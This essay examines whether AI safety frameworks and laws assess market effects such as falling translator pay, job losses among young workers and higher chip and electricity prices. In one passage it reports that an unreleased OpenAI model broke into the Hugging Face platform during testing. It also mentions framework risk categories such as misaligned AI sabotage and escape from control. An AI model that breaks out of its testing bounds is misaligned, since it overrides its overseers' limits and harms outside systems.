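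In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case for AI. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that tests before release reveal much about use afterwards. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis, made by Epic, looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. If a developer can misjudge its own product's accuracy that badly, its forecast of the product's effect on wages deserves even less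 trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb and recover from shocks of any kind. The Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their essay (2025) lists four groups of measures: protecting democratic institutions and civil society, building the technical and policy capacity that defences need, taking steps that would help however AI develops, and taking steps that make sense if people keep control of AI. Gathering evidence is also a goal in itself. For translators, a resilient policy might mean publishing regular figures on rates and offering wage insurance or retraining once rates fall past a set point. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of adapting after a shock is the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. New curbs on trading followed it.

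*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) raises one objection to drastic measures in a passage quoted by Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay: they "restrict activity based on anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones". Holding back a translation system because economists expect pay to fall would be such a restriction.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the resilience argument mainly for catastrophic risks, however, so applying it to wages takes it beyond its main purpose. A reviewer for Jotwell, where law professors recommend recent scholarship, says the argument does not extend to laws about harms that AI is already causing, including labour displacement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make exceptions for translators and copywriters, who have already lost substantial numbers of jobs. Their prediction of slow change may also need revising.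 They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, which is old evidence for this technology. If firms adopt AI much faster than they adopted electricity, governments will have less time to measure a problem and respond to it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk sum up the policy as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", and the second part would speed up adoption.

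### Effects that are hard to undo

The main objection to monitoring is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, that by the time an effect shows up in the statistics, it may be expensive or impossible to reverse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe automation decisions as largely irreversible, since firms sink large sums into them and lose customers to competitors if they hold back. Skills are also slow to rebuild. Trading curbs could come after the flash crash because markets reopen the next morning. But if the Quebec translators who were thinking of leaving actually left, and universities then closed their courses, it would take years to rebuild a trained workforce even if rates later rose.

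A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether the loss continues after officials respond. Suppose a release might cause a net loss of $200 million a year, and statisticians and officials would need three years to notice and respond. If their response ended the loss completely, waiting would cost $600 million in the bad case. A $200 million precaution that prevented the loss would then be worth taking only if the chance of the bad case exceeded one in three. If half of the annual loss instead continued for another ten years, the bad case would cost $1.6 billion, and the same precaution would be worth taking at any chance above one in eight.

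Advocates of monitoring can answer that nobody knows whether the chance is one in three or one in eight, and for most products they are probably right. But it is often easier to judge whether an effect would last than how big it will be. A developer can reprice or withdraw a translation service that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Collingridge's preference for correctable choices would favour the hosted version, at least at first, without anyone having to predict what translators will earn.

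Monitoring also takes preparation. *Radical Optionality*, which is about far more powerful AI than a translation system, argues that governments must start building the capacity to oversee such technology before it exists, because doing so takes years. Even a modest monitoring scheme for translators would need reliable pay figures from before the release to measure how far rates had fallen. Existing surveys disagree about whether most translators' rates have fallen at all.

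## What current AI assessments cover

Critics say that assessors leave out market effects, and the documents that govern AI assessments mostly support this criticism. The exceptions include EU guidance, which names economic security as a risk to consider, and several frameworks that measure harm partly in dollars. But developers then apply further criteria to decide which risks to assess in full, and a fall in wages would rarely meet them.

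### Economic security in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that those who follow the Code also comply with the Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these duties would bind only about 5 to 15 companies, which would probably not include a firm that makes only a translation product.

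The part of the Code reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also list other risks their model could pose. The examples in Appendix 1.1 include economic security, concentration of power, the environment, public mental health and non-human welfare. The Code doesn't define economic security, which could mean household incomes or Europe's supply of computer chips. Still, a conscientious developer would have to ask whether its model threatens people's livelihoods.

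Anything on that list then has to pass a filter. Appendix 1.2.1 gives the "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk:

- it is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market;
- this impact can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

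Falling translation rates would probably fail the capabilities test because they are not specific to today's most advanced models. Translators were already losing work to ordinary machine translation before those models existed. The effects of a model that could do most office work might pass every test, because no weaker model could have the same effects. The Code also lists characteristics that count towards treating a risk as systemic, such as growing with the number of users or being hard to reverse, and a shrinking profession has some of these.

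If a developer classifies a risk as systemic, it must write scenarios for that risk, estimate its probability and severity, decide in advance how much of it is acceptable, and hold back the model until the risk falls within that limit. For the four compulsory risks, the limits must refer to the model's capabilities. For other risks, the developer may choose different criteria if capabilities are a poor guide, and one of the Code's sample formats is a range of damage in euros. The Code would therefore allow an estimate of wage losses. But a developer that classified wage losses as a systemic risk would have to tell regulators how large a loss it considers acceptable. It can avoid this by concluding that the risk is not systemic, and most developers will probably do so.

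The Code's suggested research methods also tend not to focus on wages. It lists "market analyses", but its example is a comparison with the capabilities of other models on sale. It suggests forecasting trends in computing power, algorithms, data and energy use. However, it also suggests interviews, surveys of affected people and regular talks with them after release, which are roughly what a study of translators would need.

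Outsiders can't easily check what developers do with their lists because, as CSET notes, developers have to publish summaries only under limited conditions. The best public evidence is probably OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), its public summary under the Code. It says that OpenAI's definition of systemic risk "currently addresses" four categories, which are the four compulsory ones. OpenAI may have considered economic security, but it did not make it a separate category.

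### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's own rules for deciding which risks to track are stricter. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and covers dangerous capabilities that OpenAI measures before it deploys a model. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Falling pay for translators would do badly on most of them:

| Criterion | What it requires | Falling pay for translators |
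|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to a severe harm | The path is clear, but the harm is too small |
| Measurable | Tests of capability that closely track the potential for harm | Doubtful, since tests can measure translation quality but not what agencies will pay |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No: the 50,000 translators in the invented example earn only $2 billion a year between them |
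| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Probably not, since machine translation was already common |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can repair | Mostly not, since rates fall over years and governments could compensate those who lose |

Translators are a small profession, though, and the result could be different for a model that lowered pay across the economy. US output is roughly $30 trillion a year, and about 60 per cent of it goes to labour. A fall of 1 per cent in labour income would therefore come to

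$30 trillion × 0.6 × 0.01 = $180 billion a year,

which would reach "hundreds of billions" within two years. The effect might well be new, because no tool available in 2021 could do most office work. OpenAI does not explain whether "economic damage" includes money that moves from workers to customers or shareholders. If it does, severity would no longer keep wages out.

The last criterion, whether a feasible remedy exists, would then matter most. A fall in wages looks remediable, because taxes, benefits and retraining are feasible ways to make up for lost pay. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could lose their influence over the economy, there may be no remedy by the time the loss is obvious. The criterion also doesn't cover whether a government will adopt a feasible remedy.

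OpenAI does not always require a predictable chain of events. It tracks AI self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI research, partly because a rapid and hard-to-follow acceleration could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". OpenAI seems to make an exception for this indirect effect because it can measure how well a model does AI research and fears that the outcome could be irreversible.

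OpenAI has also moved persuasion, a diffuse social risk, out of this framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle it through rules for how its models behave, limits on their use in political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Manipulation is back in the *Frontier Governance Framework* because the EU Code makes it compulsory. Even there, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may suit such risks better than testing a model beforehand. The argument for monitoring market effects is the same. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests that a law can require a developer to consider a diffuse risk without producing much pre-release testing for it.

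OpenAI may replace its April 2025 framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began a rewrite in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing and its Astra model appeared to be nearing a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI kept using the existing framework in the meantime. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The April 2025 text was still the latest published version in early December 2026. Neither reason for the rewrite suggests that the new version will cover wages or prices. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is organised around containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and preventing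 misuse after release.

### Anthropic and Google

Other developers have made similar choices. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies that have published such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In its original 2024 comparison, METR found that every policy it studied relied on capability thresholds, which are abilities that would call for stronger safeguards if a model had them, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

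Two of the most detailed policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Here is how they compare with OpenAI's:

| Framework | Risks it tracks | Closest reference to wider effects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
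| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research in key fields | Catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
| Google, April 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Automated AI research could lead to severe harm through "structural risks" |

Google's phrase "structural risks" recalls Zwetsloot and Dafoe's category, but it has a minor role in the framework. Google tests whether a model can automate AI research, and mentions structural risks, alongside misuse and misalignment, as one way that ability could lead to severe harm. It sets no threshold for structural risks themselves. Google does say that it will keep considering whether other kinds of risk belong in the framework, and that its other safety practices address less severe risks.

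Anthropic's definition of catastrophe is broad enough to include an economic collapse, but none of its thresholds would detect one in advance. The closest is the threshold for automated research, which refers to "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", a phrase that has more to do with power between states than with people's incomes. Anthropic says that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns, so its work on AI's economic effects is separate from this process. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December 2026.

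Two features of Anthropic's policy would suit the assessment of market effects better than an ordinary release test does. First, Anthropic publishes a "Risk Report" every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models together, with separate updates when a new model is significantly more capable. Second, it commits to acknowledging when its models pose a large risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. An assessment of this kind would cover the combined loss from the ten translation releases in the invented example, but Anthropic assesses only catastrophic risks this way.

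The other feature is that each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. Cheaper services are an obvious benefit of AI, and they are also a market effect. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to count what people other than customers lose from lower prices, though it would be odd to ignore those losses while counting what customers gain.

Anthropic redesigned the policy in February 2026 because it had come to see catastrophic risk as a collective problem. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because if a careful developer pauses, careless ones may take its place. The same reasoning applies to wages, perhaps more strongly, since a translation agency can switch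 AI suppliers in an afternoon.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's law is the clearest about which risks it excludes. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". It defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

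Pay cuts do not meet this definition, for several reasons. No single incident causes them, lost future earnings are not obviously property, and a model that translates well is doing none of the things on the list. The Act also states that a fall in the value of equity, meaning company shares, does not count as damage to or loss of property, which excludes some very large market effects. In January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had thought. Without the exclusion, someone might have argued that such a release was a catastrophe, with losses hundreds of times the threshold, even though it caused no physical damage and rival firms and their customers stood to gain.

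OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also its compliance document for California, and it uses nearly the same threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. The financial threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. The 50,000 translators in the invented example would still each have to lose $20,000 in a year, half of their income, to reach it. Even then, the loss would not meet the definition, because it would come from thousands of separate decisions by agencies rather than a single incident.

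Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense instead of the statutory one, and the company addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. If other governments copy the law's definition, they will also copy its single-incident rule.

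### Assessments by the organisations that use AI

Some laws require organisations that use AI to carry out assessments. Under the EU's AI Act, certain users of "high-risk" systems must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms those people face, how humans will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028.

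An employment office that uses AI to sort benefit claims would have to consider claimants who might wrongly lose their money. It might also consider its own caseworkers, because EU law recognises rights to work and to fair working conditions. But people have no fundamental right to a stable price for their services, and each assessment covers only one organisation's use of one system. A freelance translator who loses commissions because hundreds of firms have bought similar AI tools would therefore not appear in any of those firms' assessments.

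Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they automate administrative decisions, such as who receives a permit or a benefit. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. Some questions cover how the decision will affect people's economic interests, how long the effects will last and whether they are reversible.

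In this questionnaire, these questions concern the people a decision is about, though they would also suit an assessment of market effects. A company that loses its licence because of an automated ruling suffers a direct effect. A department that bought a translation system would probably not need the questionnaire, because translating a letter is not an administrative decision.

US federal documents about AI show the same pattern overall. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 of them from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. Almost half (332) mentioned attacks on AI systems or weaknesses in their security. Only 36 mentioned inequality or worse jobs, and 7 of those described measures in any detail. Another 16 mentioned AI devaluing human effort, none of them in detail.

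Hung and colleagues suggest that documents tend to give little coverage to harms that are indirect or cumulative and for which nobody is clearly responsible. Most market effects fit this description. The study's evidence is limited, however, because a language model sorted the documents after a trial that compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents. More importantly, the collection generally leaves out laws that aren't specifically about AI, such as those on unemployment insurance, minimum wages and competition, which all deal with the effects of technology on incomes.

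### What researchers and developers report

Requiring assessors to think broadly does not guarantee that they will. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including ethical aspects and consequences for society. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of these statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. They found that researchers raised labour, along with bias, privacy and the environment, but varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they acknowledged. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from the whole conference and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance.

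NeurIPS replaced its broader impact statement with a checklist in 2021. Some researchers had mentioned jobs when asked how their work might affect society. But a paragraph at the end of a technical paper was unlikely to include a wage forecast, and many of the papers were too far from any product to support one.

The largest study of product assessments is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). It scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers, on how much detail each gave about seven kinds of social impact. The release reports averaged 0.77 and the later sources 2.64. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was also declining.

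Part of that gap probably comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for outside research on each kind of impact, so a paper about bias naturally covered bias in detail, while a release report has to cover a whole model. In interviews, both commercial and non-profit developers indicated that they gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a rule required them. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows what a model cost, where its data came from and what conditions its data workers had.

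This study did not cover market effects, so it does not show that developers ignore them. Two of its seven categories sound economic, but neither concerns people whom the model might replace. "Financial costs" are the costs of training and running the model, and "data and content moderation labor" refers to the working conditions of people who prepare data or screen content. The study follows an earlier classification that separates a model's own properties from its effects on people and society, and it excludes the latter, including inequality and effects on labour. Reuel and colleagues chose the properties that developers control and can often assess without knowing how customers will use the model.

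The study supports the critics only indirectly. If developers say little about a model's energy use, which they could measure, they are unlikely to say much about its effect on wages, which they can't. The study also shows that even researchers who want broader assessments limit them to about the same scope as developers do, and for a similar reason.

A few release documents discuss economic effects. The 2021 Codex paper covers labour markets, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) has a section on economic impacts. The system card predicts that GPT-4 will affect even jobs that require years of education, such as legal work, and says OpenAI will monitor the results through surveys and experiments. It does not estimate how many jobs or how much pay will be affected.

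The same document comes closer to a forecast in its section on "acceleration", the danger that a release will make rival developers hurry and neglect safety. Before release, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how the launch's timing, publicity and sales strategy would affect this danger. They predicted that a further six-month delay and a quieter launch would each reduce it. Acceleration is not a market effect as such, but it depends on how other firms respond and affects people who never use the model. The same kind of assessment could ask forecasters what agencies would be paying translators a year after release.

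## How large AI's market effects have been

Economists have looked for AI's market effects in payrolls, freelance work, and the prices of memory chips and electricity. Jobs have had most of the attention, but the price effects are easier to trace to AI because an AI company's purchase of memory chips leaves a record, while a firm that decides not to hire a graduate rarely records why.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

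The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update of a study first published in August 2025, follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by "exposure", an estimate of how far a language model could take over an occupation's tasks, and compares employment in each fifth with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

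Across all ages the differences are small. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 per cent and in the most exposed fifth by about 4 per cent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 per cent, while in the other three it rose by about 10 per cent. The headline figure compares the two:

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

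Nearly half of the 19 per cent comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and AI may have caused some of that growth. Suppose exposed and less exposed jobs each employ 1,000 young people, and 50 graduates who would have taken exposed jobs take less exposed ones instead. Exposed jobs now employ 950 and less exposed jobs 1,050, a gap of 9.5 per cent, although exposed employment fell by only 5 per cent and nobody is out of work.

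Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some respects before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap between them also shrinks when the researchers control for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which over-represents large firms and exposed occupations.

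Interest rates are the main rival explanation, since they rose sharply in 2022 and firms that borrow less hire less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. But any general hiring slowdown hurts newcomers most, so the age pattern alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. The concentration of the decline in jobs that people use AI to automate is better evidence, because there is no obvious reason higher interest rates would reduce hiring more in those jobs. According to a policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, other researchers have since found weaker hiring of young exposed workers in both the United States and Britain.

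### Why the Danish study found almost nothing

Danish data allow a more direct test, because they show which workers and workplaces took up AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the survey. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

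Chatbots had an average effect of zero on earnings and hours, even for people who used them every day, and the average estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Chatbots had changed the work itself more. In workplaces that encouraged their use and provided tools and training, 19 per cent of workers said they saved over an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks.

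Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, which is the best evidence against attributing the decline to AI.

The Danish study compares users with non-users, so it can miss a market effect that reaches both. If machine translation lowered the going rate from 10 cents a word to 6 for every freelancer in a city, users and non-users would both lose 40 per cent, and a comparison between them would show no effect. The study is strong evidence that chatbots had not changed their users' pay relative to their colleagues'. It is much weaker evidence about wages across a whole occupation, which is the effect that critics of narrow assessments have in mind. Comparing occupations by exposure, as the ADP study does, would detect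 such a fall, but it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened to those occupations.

The records also end in December 2024, before firms had much experience with AI that carries out long tasks on its own. AI adoption has grown since then. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, cite a survey in which two thirds of Texas firms reported using AI in May 2026, up from 40 per cent two years earlier.

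### Unemployment figures

Several American analyses of unemployment or the mix of occupations find no clear sign of an effect from AI. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks whether the mix of jobs is changing as it would under large-scale automation. Its researchers explained for Brookings in 2025 that if AI were replacing workers at scale, the jobs most at risk should employ fewer people, but after 33 months they found a broadly stable labour market. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment.

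Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, came to a similar view in July 2026. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his finding that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. The national rate was 4.2 per cent. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI could raise it to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. An AI company has an interest in reassuring people about jobs, but McCrory was contradicting his own chief executive.

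McCrory's test would probably miss much of a hiring slowdown. US statistics classify unemployed people by the last job they held, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or accountant. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoid this problem by grouping people by age and education. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and found no significant rise in recent graduates' relative unemployment in June, July and August 2026. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the recent graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but summer 2026 still did not stand out.

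However, graduates can avoid unemployment by taking worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that graduates of the most AI-exposed degree courses had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved to lower-paying sectors. A loss that falls mainly on some degree subjects could easily fail to show up in Fairlie and Wu's average for all graduates.

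The payroll study and the national statistics conflict less than they seem to, because young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated that if every young worker missing from the most exposed jobs had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points, or about 170,000 people in a labour force of about 170 million. Smith (2026), another economist at the bank, is more willing to name AI as a cause, and concludes in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that it has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

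### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which a former US commerce secretary co-founded, gives a larger estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises the report. The report projects the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar employment forward to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual figure of about 31.9 million. The researchers say the shortfall consists of people firms never hired rather than people they laid off.

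The size of such a shortfall depends on the trend used to calculate it. If white-collar employment had been due to grow 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than before, the shortfall over seven years would be about 0.7 million jobs smaller. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. AI could have helped to cause it, but the report does not estimate AI's share.

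White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. This fall is harder to dismiss than a shortfall against a trend, but its cause still has to be established. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) tried to divide the worsening in young people's job prospects between April 2023 and December 2025 among five factors. A general decline in job openings accounted for the largest share, and changes in demand for AI-related jobs for a smaller but meaningful one, particularly among new graduates.

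### Pay

Average weekly pay in the US has risen by 7.5 per cent since autumn 2022, and by 8.5 per cent in the industries most exposed to AI, according to Dallas Fed figures reported by The Dallas Express. Pay in those industries might be expected to fall if AI were taking work away, but averages can mislead when firms stop hiring juniors. A firm with ten senior staff on $100,000 and five juniors on $60,000 pays about $86,700 on average. If two juniors leave and aren't replaced, the average rises to about $90,800 without anyone getting a raise.

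In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They find no effect on employment but a loss in pay, the reverse of the ADP study. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in occupations where people use Claude heavily, a loss they estimate at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The largest losses were among low-paid service workers. This is a reason for caution, because low wages had risen unusually fast during the labour shortage after the pandemic and their growth would have slowed anyway.

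Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had adjusted but base pay had not. Until studies agree on whether employers are cutting jobs or pay, it is hard to treat job or pay losses as an established effect of AI.

### Memory chips and electricity

AI's effect on the price of memory chips is much more visible. AI data centres need a great deal of memory, and phone and computer makers buy from the same few manufacturers. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) describes a December forecast by IDC, a market research firm. IDC says supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14 per cent. It also expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million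 in 2025.

Before the shortage the world bought roughly 1.25 billion smartphones a year at an average of about $450. A rise of 29 per cent adds about $130 to each phone, and on the 1.08 billion or so that people would still buy, that comes to

1.08 billion × $130 ≈ $140 billion.

The rise in the average price overstates how much more expensive a given phone has become, because the average also goes up when cheap models disappear from the shops. Their disappearance is the bigger problem for people who could only afford a cheap model. About 175 million fewer phones would be sold, and many of the people who go without will never have used an AI model.

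Electricity works in a similar way where supply is short. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 US states and Washington DC, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available at peak times, and its customers cover the cost. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated one of these auctions without existing and expected data centres. In June 2025 it estimated that they had added $9.3 billion to the cost for the following year. This is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay part of it. Not all of the increase is due to AI, because data centres also do a great deal of other work.

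Extra demand does not always raise bills. Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, found that growing demand had tended to hold prices down in recent years, because utilities could spread their fixed network costs over more sales. The PJM result depends on power stations taking longer to build than data centres.

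Release assessments do not seem to have anticipated either effect. OpenAI's Codex paper and *GPT-4 System Card* both discuss economics, but in terms of jobs and software, and none of the main safety frameworks has a category for how AI developers' purchases affect other buyers' prices. An assessor looking at one model would have had trouble seeing this effect, since the whole industry's orders cause the shortage. But a developer knows its own orders for chips and power long before it releases a model, which is not true of the model's effects on wages.

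### Freelance writing

Freelance platforms are among the best places to measure how far AI replaces human work, because they record every job and ChatGPT arrived suddenly. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, compared job posts for writing and coding with posts for work that relies on manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to the others. The remaining jobs were more complex and paid better, but more freelancers competed for each one.

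Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed individual freelancers on another large platform. After ChatGPT's launch, those in writing-related occupations won about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Freelancers with strong records were not protected from these losses. Some clients may have moved to other platforms, but a shift mainly in writing, just after the launch, would be an unlikely coincidence.

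The 5 per cent figure matters for release assessments because it concerns one release. ChatGPT was the first product of its kind to reach a mass audience, and writers' earnings fell within months. If OpenAI had held it back, a rival might have released something similar soon afterwards, so the release may have brought the loss forward rather than caused all of it.

In translation, such losses have added up over a longer period. Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimated that the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. That is a large number for a small profession, but about 1.8% of the Burning Glass shortfall.

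### Breaches and expert rankings

Direct harms also grew in 2026, most visibly in computer security. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the methods were familiar but faster, cheaper and more persistent. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the daily rate in the spring.

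The victims of these attacks suffer direct effects even if they have never used AI. Attribution is uncertain here too. Observers think many of the Japanese breaches involved AI, but a regulator's count of reports doesn't show how many would have happened without it. Nor does it show what the breaches cost, since a leaked mailing list and a hospital's loss of its records each count as one breach.

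The fullest attempt to compare such different risks is the survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave the highest severity scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, to:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
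| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The absence of inequality and unemployment is weaker evidence against the critics than it first appears. Power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, some of which works through markets, and competitive dynamics concerns rivalry between developers. The scores are also almost identical, with gaps far smaller than the experts' uncertainty about a single risk. The 95 per cent interval for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, is 15 to 27.5 per cent.

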